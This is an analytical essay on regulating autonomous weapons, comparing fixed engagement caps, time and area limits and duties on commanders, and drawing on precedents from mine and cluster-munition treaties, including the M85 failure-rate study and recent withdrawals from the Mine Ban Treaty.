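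Designers could also give the weapon profiles of things that should stop it from firing, such as an ambulance near the target. Article 36 objects that the law presumes an object is civilian unless there is evidence to the contrary, whereas this feature would require civilians to display the right signs to be safe. An ambulance with obscured markings would get no protection. Article 36 also warns that users might rely on the feature to fire into places they know little about, which could increase the total number of strikes. It therefore suggests users estimate civilian harm as if the feature did not work. It is less worried about a ship's gun that stops when an aircraft is about to cross its line of fire, because the setting is controlled and aircraft can appear there in only a few ways.

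A weapon that adapts its behaviour during a mission might also relax any cap or boundary held in its software. The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 calls on states to ensure that a system cannot significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning.

### When the weapon reaches a limit

A weapon that has used up its time or its engagements may still be in the air with live ammunition. It can stop, return or destroy itself, but each option has drawbacks. Returning takes fuel and a safe route. Self-destruction drops fragments on people below, and a munition that only disarms itself lands with explosive still inside. These mechanisms also sometimes fail, as they have in mines and submunitions. The GGE on LAWS draft calls for weapons that people can deactivate in a timely manner "and/or" that have self-destruct, self-deactivation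 or self-neutralisation mechanisms. Because of the "and/or", a remote off-switch would be enough, but it would not work once an enemy had jammed the radio link.

A weapon that requires re-authorisation sends its operator images or other sensor data showing what it has struck, then waits for permission to continue. According to the ICRC, to intervene in an autonomous system, a person needs to understand the situation and have enough time and a working means of control. A long pause gives the operator time to think, but the targets may escape. The communications link adds a further delay, which Boulanin and colleagues put at anything from milliseconds to minutes.

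Designers also have to decide what the weapon does if no answer comes. If it stays stopped, an enemy can disable it by jamming the link, but if it carries on, jamming removes the human check. Militaries have a strong reason to prefer a weapon that carries on. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), a paper on military uses of AI, describes systems in which autonomy serves as a fail-safe. It takes over when electronic warfare cuts off the operator, so the mission can still succeed.

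Where jamming is likely, Boulanin and colleagues see a greater need for other limits, such as a restricted type of target and a fail-safe mechanism. For example, a designer could let a weapon that has lost contact carry out one more engagement, against a narrow class of target, and then shut down. Jamming would then prevent some of the user's planned engagements, but the weapon still could not exceed its cap.

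### A worked example

An example with invented figures shows how differently these limits affect mistakes. Suppose an area holds 4 military vehicles and 400 civilian ones. A weapon examines each vehicle once, in no particular order. It detects a military vehicle 90 per cent of the time and mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one 1 per cent of the time. Without a cap, the expected number of engagements is

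$$4 \times 0.9 + 400 \times 0.01 = 3.6 + 4 = 7.6.$$

More than half of the strikes, about 4 of the 7.6, are wrong, even though the weapon judges 99 out of 100 civilian vehicles correctly. There are so many civilian vehicles that a small error rate produces about as many false matches as there are correct ones. Article 36 similarly notes that, for a weapon that strikes only once, the chance of hitting a military vehicle may depend directly on how many civilian vehicles are in the area.

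With a cap of 2, the weapon stops after two engagements, of which about 1 is wrong. The cap prevents about 3 wrong strikes, but also between 2 and 3 correct ones. About half the strikes are still wrong because the cap does not improve the weapon's recognition.

| Limit | Correct strikes | Wrong strikes | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | 4 | 53% |
| Cap of 2 engagements | About 1 | About 1 | About half |
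| Timer that ends the search halfway | 1.8 | 2 | 53% |
| Boundary that leaves out 360 of the civilian vehicles | 3.6 | 0.4 | 10% |
| Narrower profile (detects 70%, mistakes 0.1%) | 2.8 | 0.4 | 12.5% |

On the table's figures alone, the boundary and the narrower profile are far better than the cap, because they remove most of the wrong strikes and few or none of the correct ones. But they rely on knowledge the user may not have, of where the civilian vehicles are and whether the profile will perform in the town as it did on the test range. The cap limits the total harm from one weapon even when everyone is mistaken about the error rate. If the true error rate in this town were 5 per cent instead of 1, an uncapped weapon would make about 20 wrong strikes, while a weapon with a cap of 2 could make no more than 2.

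The table's figures also depend on the weapon assessing each vehicle only once. A loitering munition may pass over the same street many times. If it made ten independent assessments of each vehicle, the chance of mistaking a given civilian vehicle for a target at least once would be $1 - 0.99^{10}$, or nearly 10 per cent. About 38 civilian vehicles would then be mistaken for targets. A timer would reduce mistaken matches by more than the table suggests, because it would cut out repeated assessments of the same vehicles.

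If a commander sends ten weapons, each with a cap of 2, into ten such areas, they will together make about 10 wrong strikes, even though every weapon stays within its limit. A cap on each weapon therefore does not limit the total harm from an operation.

Sending all ten into the same area could be worse. They are allowed 20 engagements between them, but there are only 4 military vehicles, so most of the strikes will be wrong if the weapons keep searching until they have used their allowances. If each weapon's mistakes were independent of the others', about 15 strikes would be wrong. If the weapons all made the same mistakes, as weapons running the same software might, and did not hit anything twice, they would strike the same 4 or so civilian vehicles as a single uncapped weapon, and the caps would have achieved nothing.

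How much a pause for human review can help also depends on whether errors are random or repeated. Suppose the 1 per cent comes entirely from one model of lorry, which always fits the profile and made up 1 in 100 civilian vehicles during testing. This town has 60 of them. An uncapped weapon would strike all 60. A weapon that paused after two engagements would almost certainly have hit at least one lorry, and an operator who recognised it in the images could stop the remaining strikes.

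If the errors were random, the operator would learn much less from a wrong strike. It would be a reason to doubt that the weapon suited the area, but it would not help the operator predict which vehicle the weapon would mistake next. The ICRC distinguishes reliability (how often a system fails) from predictability (how it will perform in a particular circumstance). In the lorry example, the weapon's average reliability is unchanged, and only its performance in this town has collapsed.

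### What counts as one engagement

An engagement counter needs an exact definition of an engagement. A burst fired at one missile counts as one engagement, however many rounds it uses. Counting rounds instead would be easier to check, since an inspector could compare the ammunition before and after a mission. But a cap of 500 rounds would allow the weapon to fire at five targets with 100 rounds each, or at fifty targets with 10 rounds each.

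If a gun misses a missile and fires at it again, it is natural to count both shots as one engagement, because the gun has selected no new target. According to a UN transcript, Israel argued at the GGE's last session, in September 2026, that where personnel have determined the specific target or targets, a human has already made the critical targeting judgement. On that argument, a repeat shot at such a target would need no further judgement. That is reasonable for a missile, which remains a threat until it breaks up. But after a first hit on a vehicle, the crew may be climbing out wounded or with their hands up, so a second shot raises a new legal question even though the target is the same. The argument also does not cover a target that the weapon found for itself, because no person had determined it.

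The count also depends on how well the weapon keeps track of objects. When a radar loses a missile for a moment and picks it up again, the software may register a new target and count two engagements instead of one. If two lorries are parked close together, the software may register them as a single object, and the weapon may strike both but count only one engagement. A regulator could avoid these problems by counting each command to fire, which depends less on how the software identifies objects. However, a gun that often needed a second burst would reach its cap sooner.

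A cap on engagements also needs a limit on how many munitions the weapon may use on each target. Air-defence crews often fire two interceptors at one incoming missile to improve the chance of a hit. If engagements are counted by target, this is one engagement with twice the force, and a cap of one engagement would also allow twenty warheads on a single building. Even with both limits, one large warhead may destroy three vehicles when the weapon has selected only one of them.

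A cap on engagements per system is harder to apply to groups of weapons than to single ones. The GGE on LAWS draft characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system as "a functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons and technological components". A dozen drones that share sensor data and divide the targets among themselves could therefore be one system with one cap, while a dozen unlinked Harpys would be twelve systems with twelve caps, although the people below might be in much the same danger. A military could also gain engagements by cutting the links between its drones. Counting engagements per human order would prevent this, because if one order launched twelve munitions, all their engagements would count towards one cap.

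A cap shared among several weapons is harder to enforce inside the weapons themselves. Suppose twelve drones share a limit of six engagements and check a common counter by radio. When one engagement remains, two drones may both read the counter and fire at the same moment. Requiring each drone to reserve the engagement and wait for confirmation would prevent this, but the confirmation won't arrive if the radio link is jammed.

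Alternatively, the user can divide the allowance before launch, giving six drones one engagement each and sending the other six only to search. The group then cannot exceed its cap, even if the drones lose all contact with one another. But if the enemy shoots down an armed drone, its engagement is lost, and the drone that finds a target may be unable to strike it.

### The case for fixed limits

A fixed limit is clear to everyone beforehand. If a munition physically cannot carry out a third engagement, nobody has to argue about whether a third would have been reasonable. The limit is the same for a careful commander and a reckless one. It does not change when a unit is losing or a superior demands results, which is when users are most likely to breach a duty placed on them.

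Engineers can also test such a limit before anyone uses the weapon, by running the weapon through thousands of simulated engagements to see whether it ever exceeds the cap. Unlike a measured error rate, the result should hold almost anywhere. No test can establish how a future commander will judge a situation. The ICRC expects that constraints on an autonomous system's task, environment, duration and area can make the consequences of its use more predictable, although it does not think they remove all unpredictability.

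The best reason for a fixed cap may be that it limits the damage from faults nobody anticipated. A target profile protects only the civilian objects its designers considered, and human review works only if the operator can recognise a wrong strike. A cap is crude, but a cap of two limits the loss to two strikes per activation even if nobody understands what went wrong.

### Objections and replies

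Article 36 objects that any figure would be arbitrary. A defender of caps could answer that speed limits are arbitrary too, since no one can show that 50 kilometres an hour is a better limit than 52, yet they save lives. The comparison is only partly convincing, because driving faster is more dangerous on nearly every road, whereas the number of engagements is a poor guide to danger without knowing where the weapon is and what it is firing at.

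A ship under mass attack is the hardest case for a cap. Suppose twenty missiles approach a ship whose gun is capped at ten engagements. The crew would have to re-authorise the gun in the middle of the attack, and a missile flying at 300 metres a second crosses Phalanx's entire range in five seconds, so the ship could be sunk if the cap is set too low. Boulanin and colleagues cite this kind of attack as a case where the weapon must work at machine speed. They propose compensating for the weaker supervision with stricter controls on the weapon's surroundings and its other parameters.

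States could also set different caps for different targets and places. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) argue against a single standard of human control for all autonomous weapons, because certain defences against rockets and missiles may need less control than weapons that look for targets in populated areas. By the same reasoning, states might set a high cap, or none, for guns that can engage only incoming missiles, a low cap for weapons that strike vehicles on land, and a cap of zero for attacks on people. If the strict cap were the default and each exception needed international agreement, a new type of weapon would still be capped while states argued over its category.

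Using different ceilings resolves the objection about the ship, but loses some of the simplicity that made a fixed cap attractive. When the ship enters a harbour, the gun has to be switched to the lower ceiling. Either the crew does this, and safety again depends on a user obligation, or the weapon does it based on its own position, and safety depends on navigation, with all the problems of a geographic boundary.

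A fixed cap can also become outdated as technology improves. If better sensors in the worked example reduced mistakes about civilian vehicles from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent, an uncapped weapon would make 3.6 correct strikes and 0.04 wrong ones per mission. A cap of 2 would prevent roughly one wrong strike every 55 missions, but it would also prevent about 1.6 correct strikes per mission. Few commanders would accept that exchange. Boulanin and colleagues recommend that new rules focus on human obligations rather than technological fixes, partly so that the rules stay relevant as technology changes. States could instead revise the cap every few years, but they would have to agree on how accurate the weapons had become, and militaries that wanted a higher cap would probably hold most of the evidence.

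Users can also get around a cap by fielding more weapons. A force that wants forty engagements from munitions limited to two each can launch twenty of them, and the cheaper they are, the less the cap restrains it. A cap per order or per operation would prevent this, but a device inside one weapon cannot count strikes by others it has no contact with. Someone outside the weapons has to keep the total, so such a cap has to be at least partly an obligation on users. *Demonstrating Restraint* raises a similar problem about whole arsenals. Weapons with built-in constraints reassure a rival only if they make up a large enough share of a state's forces and the rival can check that the state is not building unconstrained replacements.

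An update can also change a cap held in software. Engineers can make changes harder by storing the cap in memory that nobody can rewrite, or by building it into a circuit. One precedent is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone from firing a nuclear weapon without authorisation. *Demonstrating Restraint* treats these locks as support for the idea that states can credibly lock certain weapons, but points out that they restrain individuals, not the military as a whole. A hardware cap would likewise stop a crew from raising the limit in the field, but the defence ministry could order another version with a higher one, and other states might not find out without inspecting the weapon.

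Even a well-designed cap removes some capability that militaries value. Sauer, in *Stepping back from the brink* (2021), accepts that the military value of autonomy makes limits hard for states to agree to, but considers the risks greater than the benefits. Designers can reduce the loss by combining a fixed ceiling with a lower limit that commanders can adjust. A commander could then limit a drone with a hardware ceiling of eight engagements to two over a town, and allow all eight against a tank column in the desert. Nobody in the field could raise the limit above eight, and a commander who allowed eight over the town would be accountable for that choice.

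## What do earlier weapons treaties show about the two approaches?

States have limited weapons that fire without a further human decision since at least 1907, when they restricted sea mines. Some treaties set a technical standard that the weapon must meet, and others restrict where and how people may use it. One lets the user choose which kind of rule to follow. Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) acknowledges that none of these treaties fits autonomous weapons exactly, but argues that drafters can borrow from many of them.

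### Time limits on mines

A drifting mine can sink a neutral merchant ship long after the warship it was meant for has gone. *Hague Convention VIII relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (1907) therefore forbids navies from laying unanchored contact mines unless the mines become harmless at most one hour after "the person who laid them ceases to control them". Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose. Because the hour starts when control ends, not when the mine enters the water, a similar time limit for a loitering munition would start when the operator lost contact, however long the munition had been flying.

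The convention has large gaps. It covers only mines that explode on contact, and navies later turned to mines that respond to a ship's magnetism or noise. States that did not yet own suitable mines promised only to convert their stocks "as soon as possible". The convention also applies only if every state fighting in the war has joined it, a condition that no war since 1907 has strictly met. The Naval Submarine League considers the mine rules largely unenforceable and finds that they had little effect on how mines developed. The rules did, however, influence the customary law on sea mines.

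Ninety years later, states agreed on a more detailed time limit for land mines. Aircraft and artillery can scatter mines over ground that nobody has fenced or even visited. *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), a protocol to the CCW, requires manufacturers to build remotely delivered anti-personnel mines so that no more than 10 per cent of activated mines fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine also needs a back-up that disables it when an essential component, such as a battery, runs out. With both mechanisms, no more than one activated mine in a thousand may still work after 120 days.

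These figures demand much more of the back-up than of the self-destruct mechanism. Out of 1,000 mines, 100 may fail to destroy themselves, but only one may remain dangerous, so the back-up has to disable 99 of those 100:

$$0.10 \times 0.01 = 0.001.$$

A battery may well achieve this, because it goes flat whether or not anything else in the mine works. However, the figures cover only "activated" mines. Read literally, they exclude a mine that lands damaged and never arms, although a clearance team would still have to treat it as live.

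The Protocol does not specify the terrain, weather or sample size for testing these rates, and it provides for no inspectors. States report on their own compliance and consult one another. They could also postpone the self-destruct rules for up to nine years for mines they had already produced. Belarus invoked this clause in 2004, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. Scattered anti-vehicle mines need such mechanisms only "to the extent feasible".

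### Fences, records and fire

Amended Protocol II gives armies two ways to use anti-personnel mines that soldiers lay by hand. An army may leave the mines unfenced if they meet the self-destruct standard. If the mines last indefinitely, it must mark and fence the area, have soldiers monitor it to keep civilians out, and clear the mines before leaving. A technical constraint can thus replace a user obligation, and the reverse. States could offer a similar choice for autonomous weapons by allowing a munition with a low fixed cap to search for targets with little supervision and requiring an operator to watch a munition without a cap.

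An army that lays mines of any kind must record the minefield's position relative to at least two reference points, the number and type of mines, when it laid them, and how long they last. These records help teams clear the mines after the war, including any that failed to self-destruct.

The duties to fence and monitor mined areas are weakest during heavy fighting. The Protocol releases an army from these duties if enemy action drives it out of the area, although the mines it leaves behind are as dangerous as before. The army must warn civilians of mines that may affect them "unless circumstances do not permit", and it may weigh military considerations when deciding which precautions are feasible. A self-destruct timer keeps running no matter who holds the ground, which is probably the best argument the Protocol provides for technical constraints.

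Protocol III to the CCW, agreed in 1980, limits one kind of force, incendiary weapons. It forbids attacks with air-delivered incendiary weapons on any military objective within a concentration of civilians, however careful the attacker is. It allows ground-launched ones if the objective is clearly separated from the civilians and the attacker takes all feasible precautions. Under the rule on air-delivered weapons, the user has to know where the civilians are but has little else to weigh, which shows that a user obligation can be nearly as firm as a technical constraint.

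Critics object that burns are no less severe when the munition comes from a gun instead of an aircraft. They also object to the definition of an incendiary weapon, which covers only munitions "primarily designed" to start fires or burn people. Armies class many white phosphorus shells as smoke rounds, which puts them outside the definition, even though burning phosphorus causes severe wounds. A ban on autonomous weapons "designed" to attack people could have the same flaw, because a manufacturer could describe a target profile as one for motorcycles even though the weapon would kill the riders.

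### A limit on the number of submunitions

A cluster munition is a shell, rocket or bomb that releases many small explosive submunitions. The *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008) bans these weapons, but Article 2(2)(c) exempts a munition that has all of the following characteristics:

- It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
- Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
- Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object.
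- Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
- Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature.

The Cluster Munition Coalition, which campaigns for the ban, stresses that a munition meeting only four of the five conditions is still a cluster munition. BONUS and SMArt 155 are the best-known weapons that meet all five.

This clause is the closest precedent for an engagement cap. Each exempt submunition finds and strikes one target on its own, so one shell can carry out at most nine engagements after a crew fires it. The manufacturer fixes the limit, and an inspector can check it by opening the shell, counting the submunitions and weighing them. The clause also partly addresses Article 36's worry that any number would be arbitrary, since more than a hundred states have accepted this one, perhaps because the other four conditions provide much of the protection.

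The precedent has limits, though. The figure applies to each munition, not to each order to fire. The clause does not limit how long or how widely a submunition may search, and the "single target object" it detects could be a civilian bus. The drafters' stated purpose was to avoid indiscriminate area effects and the risks from unexploded submunitions, not to keep a human decision close to each engagement.

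The weight conditions also produce some odd results. The four-kilogram minimum means that fewer submunitions fit into a shell and that a child is less likely to pick one up, but it also rules out smaller charges. In effect, the drafters accepted more force per engagement in return for fewer engagements. The convention also defines cluster munitions as those whose submunitions weigh less than 20 kilograms each. A large bomb that released fifteen submunitions of 25 kilograms would fall outside the convention, so the limit of nine would not apply to it.

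### The M85 in tests and in Lebanon

Some states had wanted a different exemption in the 2008 convention, for any submunition with a self-destruct mechanism or a failure rate below a set figure such as 1 per cent. Their best example was the M85, an Israeli submunition weighing 292 grams, 49 of which fit in one artillery shell. It is designed to explode on impact. If it doesn't, a slow-burning delay is meant to set off the main charge soon afterwards.

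*M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007) compared the results of trials of the M85 submunition with what clearance teams found in southern Lebanon, where Israel had used it in its 2006 war with Hezbollah.

| Source of the figure | Share of M85 submunitions that failed |
|---|---|
| British commanders' assumption in Iraq, 2003 | 0.74% |
| Trial in Norway, 2005 | 2.3% |
| Trial in Norway, 2006, average | 1.11% |
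| Trial in Norway, 2006, strongest propellant charge | 1.47% |
| Three strike sites in Lebanon | At least 9.6%, 11.5% and 12.2% |

In the 2006 trial, the Norwegians fired 9,408 submunitions onto flat, hard gravel, and 104 failed to explode. With a sample that large, chance would explain an error of only about 0.2 percentage points either way. The gap between 1 and 10 per cent must therefore come mostly from differences between the test range and the war, or from how the researchers came to study those three sites.

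The choice of sites biased the failure rate upwards. Clearance organisations had reported them because they contained unexploded submunitions, so the researchers would not have heard about a site with none. Suppose a single shell hit each site and the true failure rate was 1 per cent. All 49 submunitions would then work in $0.99^{49}$, or about 61 per cent, of shells. The other 39 per cent of shells would leave 1.26 failures each on average, an apparent rate of 2.6 per cent, which is still well below 10 per cent. Places with many failures were probably also more likely to attract attention, so 10 per cent may be too high as an average for all the M85s fired into Lebanon, and King and colleagues did not present it as one. On the other hand, they left out shells that had not opened properly, including three that left 43 unexploded submunitions at one site.

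The war in Lebanon differed from the trials in several ways. The submunitions used there dated from 1990 and were older than those in the trials. Gunners under pressure can set a fuze wrongly, and olive trees can catch submunitions before they reach the ground. Stronger propellant charges make shells spin faster, which damages more of the submunitions, and some armies have guns that fire at higher speeds than any the Norwegians tested. Yet King and colleagues thought conditions in Lebanon were fairly favourable, with mostly hard ground, good weather and professional crews under little return fire. They expected worse results from old stocks fired into mud or dense vegetation.

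The trial provided very little evidence about the self-destruct mechanism. On hard gravel the impact fuze nearly always worked, so the mechanism was rarely needed. In more than nine thousand firings, it destroyed 26 submunitions and failed to destroy 9 that had armed. It therefore failed in about a quarter of the 35 cases where it could have worked, although with so few cases the true share could be anything from about one in eight to two in five. The other 95 unexploded submunitions had never armed, so the mechanism could not have acted on them. Without the mechanism, the overall failure rate would have been 1.38 per cent instead of 1.11.

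In Lebanon, too, the researchers found submunitions whose fuzes had been crushed as they left the shell or whose stabilising ribbons had torn off. This damage can stop a submunition from arming, which disables both the impact fuze and the self-destruct mechanism. The self-destruct mechanism adds much less safety as a back-up when the fault that disables the impact fuze can also disable it.

### What this implies for certified limits

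Test results are a good guide only to performance under the conditions tested, and tests in which a fail-safe mechanism rarely operates provide little evidence that it works. To certify the M85's self-destruct mechanism, engineers would have had to disable the impact fuze in thousands of submunitions. Similarly, to find out whether an autonomous weapon shuts down after leaving its boundary, engineers have to send it outside the boundary many times with its navigation jammed and its link cut.

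This problem applies to certified rates of correct target recognition, but much less to engagement counters, because those operate whenever the weapon fires. An average can also hide the worst case, as the Norwegian figure did for the strongest charge. Any treaty that set a maximum error rate would have to specify whether a weapon must meet it on average or in every setting where a military might use it.

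Even an accurate failure rate does not limit total harm. The UN-backed mine action centre in southern Lebanon estimated that Israel had fired around four million submunitions of all types into the area. A failure rate of 1 per cent would still have left about 40,000 unexploded. Limiting the number of submunitions in each shell reduces how many are left unexploded, even if the stated failure rate is wrong. At a failure rate of 10 per cent, a shell with nine submunitions leaves about one unexploded, while a shell with 49 leaves about five.

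Trust in a technical constraint can also make users less careful. King and colleagues cite an investigation of the 2003 Iraq war which found that the promised low failure rate had "lulled" British forces "into taking less care" with the M85. One explosives expert who worked there recalled finding two to four unexploded submunitions per shell, or 4 to 8 per cent. This is an impression rather than a survey result, but it suggests the troops were relying on a failure rate several times too low.

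According to Norwegian People's Aid, which published the study, it informed the 2008 negotiations, and states did not exempt submunitions merely for having self-destruct mechanisms. The exemption they adopted requires the two electronic safety features but sets no failure rate. This avoids having to certify a rate but leaves reliability unmeasured. King and colleagues note that sensor-fuzed weapons are too expensive to fire in the numbers a statistically sound test would require.

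### From regulated mines to a ban

By the mid-1990s many governments and campaigners had concluded that the CCW could not solve the problem of anti-personnel mines. Its members decide by consensus, and those that used mines most would accept only modest limits, as Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) recounts. In October 1996, five months after states had amended Protocol II, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa within fourteen months to sign a complete ban. Governments from 122 countries signed the Mine Ban Treaty there on 3 and 4 December 1997. It forbids members to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines "under any circumstances", and gives them four years to destroy their stocks.

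The ban was stricter than the 1996 rules and simpler to apply. Under those rules, a mine's legality could depend on its internal mechanism, the fence around it and whether soldiers were still monitoring the field. Under the ban, finding an anti-personnel mine in an operational depot after the deadline is enough to show a violation. Human Rights Watch argues that clear prohibitions are easier to monitor and stigmatize the weapon, which influences even states outside the treaty. There is some support for this in Global Rift, which reports that major states outside the treaty largely avoided using these mines for years and that members have destroyed more than 55 million.

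An anti-personnel mine explodes only once, so it is already limited to one engagement. States banned it by treaty anyway, because nobody decides whom it will strike and it may wait for decades. The treaty does not cover anti-vehicle mines, or mines that a soldier detonates by remote control after seeing who is there. Its drafters therefore considered human control and the type of target decisive, and a low number of engagements would not have made the weapon acceptable to them.

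### The withdrawals

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice of withdrawal from the Mine Ban Treaty on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August (Human Rights Watch, *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban*, 2025). Each withdrawal took effect six months later. Abramson (*Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, 2026) calls the five withdrawals the largest number from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. All five countries cited the threat from Russia, which never joined the treaty and has used mines extensively in Ukraine.

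The Swedish Defence Research Agency's *Från umbärlig till nödvändig?* ("From dispensable to necessary?") attributes Finland's reversal above all to new assessments of Russian strategy and tactics, based on the war in Ukraine, and partly to political changes in Finland and the United States. Stohl, in *Undermining a Landmark Landmine Convention*, argues that leaving the treaty is highly unlikely to bring Poland and the Baltic states a significant military advantage. Both may be right, since governments act on the advantage they expect a weapon to bring.

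A state that is at war when its six-month notice period ends cannot leave the treaty until the war is over. Ukraine therefore could not lawfully withdraw and instead announced that it had "suspended" the treaty, which Canada, the UN and legal experts consider impossible, according to Global Rift. Landmine Monitor (2025) found indications that Ukraine had used anti-personnel mines. The clause was meant to hold members to the ban in wartime, but although it has kept Ukraine in the treaty, it has not clearly stopped Ukraine from using mines.

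All five departing states remain parties to the amended Protocol II, so their new mines must still be detectable, and must either destroy themselves or lie in fenced and monitored areas. These states have stayed partly because the Protocol permits what they now want to do, so their membership is weak evidence that regulation lasts longer than prohibition. Russia is also a party, and its membership has not prevented mass use of mines in Ukraine.

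Technical conditions don't protect a treaty from withdrawals either. Lithuania has also left the *Convention on Cluster Munitions*, even though the convention exempts advanced weapons. Norwegian People's Aid's *Notice of Re-release* (2025), which accompanied a new release of the M85 study, cites Lithuania's withdrawal notice and disputes recent claims that better safety and self-destruct mechanisms now minimise the humanitarian problem. It argues that no new cluster munition on the market or in development meaningfully alters the study's conclusions. A treaty's durability seems to depend less on whether its limits are technical than on how much military capability a state under threat believes it is giving up.

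One obstacle from the ban did outlast Finland's membership, because Finland had destroyed its mines and now has to make new ones. *Finland's Landmine U-Turn Raises Questions About Its Global AI Control Push* (Zaghloul, 2026) reports that Finland plans to buy a million mines for €100 million, with production starting in 2028, two years after its withdrawal took effect.

### How a weapon run by software differs

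A state that left a treaty on autonomous weapons might need only hours to remove a cap in software. It could then use the same weapons without building a factory or doing anything neighbouring countries would notice. A cap built into hardware, like the number of submunitions in a shell, would take longer to undo.

Software also changes what a test can establish. M85 submunitions from the same production run are much alike, and although they age, nobody updates them remotely. A software update can make an autonomous weapon behave differently from the version engineers tested, while its casing and serial number stay the same. A recognition error in shared software can also affect every weapon that meets the same kind of vehicle, whereas one submunition in ten may fail because of its own damaged fuze.

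The self-destruct rules address submunitions that fail to explode, which cause much of the harm from these weapons. An autonomous weapon can do its worst damage while working as designed, by striking something civilian that fits its target profile. A self-destruct mechanism would make an unexploded warhead safer but would not prevent that strike. The researchers in Lebanon could also count unexploded submunitions on the ground a year later. When a loitering munition hits the wrong lorry, the wreckage looks much like that of a correct strike, and the data showing why it struck the lorry may exist only in its owner's files.

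Mines also stay where soldiers put them, unless floods or landslides move them, so an army can fence the danger area. It cannot fence the area that a loitering munition searches, and a public warning might prompt the enemy to move. But soldiers cannot call back a mine or signal to it that a ceasefire has begun. An autonomous weapon with a working link can receive a new boundary, a lower cap or an order to stop during its mission, so its user has a duty to update or stop it that a minelayer could not have performed.

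## How could an obligation on users be written and assessed?

Updating or stopping a weapon during its mission is only one duty that a treaty, national policy or military order could place on users. Drafters can write such duties in four main forms, which require users to achieve a result, set a limit, return for a new decision, or record their reasons.

### Four forms of the duty

A duty to achieve a result specifies the outcome and leaves the method to the user. It might read:

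> Users shall activate an autonomous weapon system only if they can anticipate the effects of every engagement that may follow, and can limit those effects as international humanitarian law requires.

States in Geneva have considered similar wording. A draft reproduced in Article 36's *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* forbids using weapons if users cannot anticipate and control their effects in attacks. Such a duty covers the kind of force as well as the number of engagements, and new technology will not make it obsolete. However, a lieutenant preparing for a mission could not work out from it whether to set the timer to twenty minutes or two hours. Article 36 welcomed the sentence mainly as a rationale for more concrete limits on duration, area and scale.

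A duty to set a limit requires the commander to choose the figures for each mission:

> Before each mission, the responsible commander shall fix the types of target, the munition, the area, the period and the maximum number of engagements, none of them more broadly than the commander can assess from the information available.

Although the treaty does not specify a number, the crew receives a maximum for the whole mission, so it cannot restart the count by switching the weapon off and on again.

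A duty to return for a decision, or re-authorisation, makes the first assessment expire:

> After three engagements, or as soon as users learn of a change that undermines the commander's assessment, the weapon system shall stop engaging until the commander has made a new assessment and authorised it to continue.

This wording needs both triggers because the number of strikes doesn't show whether circumstances have changed. Three strikes may pass with no change, or a column of refugees may arrive before the first. Strikes are easy to count, but somebody has to notice a change like the refugees' arrival. The words "made a new assessment" are also essential, because otherwise pressing a button would satisfy the obligation. Boulanin and colleagues warn that if a person rubber-stamps a machine's choice of target, a weapon that nominally waits for approval is in effect autonomous.

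The fourth form is a duty to record:

> Before activation, the commander shall record the limits, the information behind them and its age, and the reasons for considering the limits sufficient.

A record of the commander's reasons is mainly useful because it lets other people assess whether the commander has performed the other duties. It does not limit force by itself, since a commander can write down poor reasons for allowing forty engagements. Record-keeping also has to suit the pace of the fighting. A ship's captain cannot write out reasons while missiles approach, but could do so on entering an area and revise them when civilian traffic changes.

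### Numbers and standards

Lawyers distinguish between rules and standards. With a rule, lawmakers settle the content before anyone acts, as in "no more than three engagements per mission". With a standard, such as "no more engagements than the commander can properly assess", users have to work out what it requires in each case, and an investigator or judge may later disagree with them.

A numerical limit on engagements is easy to apply. Crews can count engagements, and two governments looking at the same mission log should reach the same total. But drafters choose the number without knowing the circumstances of each mission, so it is often unsuitable. For example, three engagements are too few for a ship facing ten missiles, while even one may be too many beside a school. A commander whose orders allow three strikes may also treat the limit as a target and assume that all three are already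 approved.

A standard can give the right answer for both the ship and the school, but only if people apply it well. Commanders cannot be certain that they have complied until they are judged by someone who knows how the mission ended. If it is unclear what the standard permits, a cautious commander will set a low limit, while a reckless one will choose the most generous reading.

Boulanin and colleagues think it may be difficult, "and perhaps counterproductive", to express human control in technical detail. At their 2019 workshop, experts worked through fictional but realistic uses of autonomous weapons on land, at sea and in the air. The exercise suggested that no single combination of controls would suit every situation. This is a good reason to keep a single worldwide numerical limit out of a treaty, but a much weaker reason to keep numerical limits out of the orders for a particular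 mission, because the commander knows the place, the target and the munition.

Under a duty to set a limit, the commander has to meet a standard when choosing the limit, which then becomes a rule for the crew. Drafters could also include a default limit with exceptions, such as no more than two engagements within five kilometres of a town unless a brigade commander gives written reasons for allowing more. The default would settle ordinary cases with little effort, but exceptions can become routine, so somebody would need to monitor how often commanders grant them.

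### The American directive

The best-known national policy is the US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), a directive on autonomy in weapon systems. It requires training, doctrine and procedures that provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will complete its engagements within a time, an area and other constraints "consistent with commander and operator intentions". If the weapon cannot do so, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. For example, if a commander intends a munition to search a valley for thirty minutes, it must not search beyond that valley or for longer than thirty minutes without further input from the operator.

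In a separate provision, the Department of Defense requires those who authorise, direct or operate these weapons to take appropriate care and to obey the law of war, any relevant treaties, the weapon's safety rules and their rules of engagement. The policy therefore relies on people to set the boundaries and on the weapon's design to keep it within them or make it stop.

The Department of Defense's original 2012 version included only a timeframe. Scharre (2023), of the think tank Center for a New American Security, notes that the revision added the geographic limit and left room for other constraints. A maximum number of engagements could be one of these, although the clause does not list it. Scharre also points out that the revision replaced "ensure" with the weaker "provide sufficient confidence". The newer wording is arguably more realistic, since testing cannot guarantee how a weapon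 will behave in combat, but it lets the department decide how much confidence is enough.

The clause on time and area has a larger gap. It requires the weapon to operate within the commander's intentions but doesn't limit what the commander may intend. A weapon that followed a very broad order with no cap on strikes would satisfy the clause. Only the law of war and the general duty of care would limit such an order.

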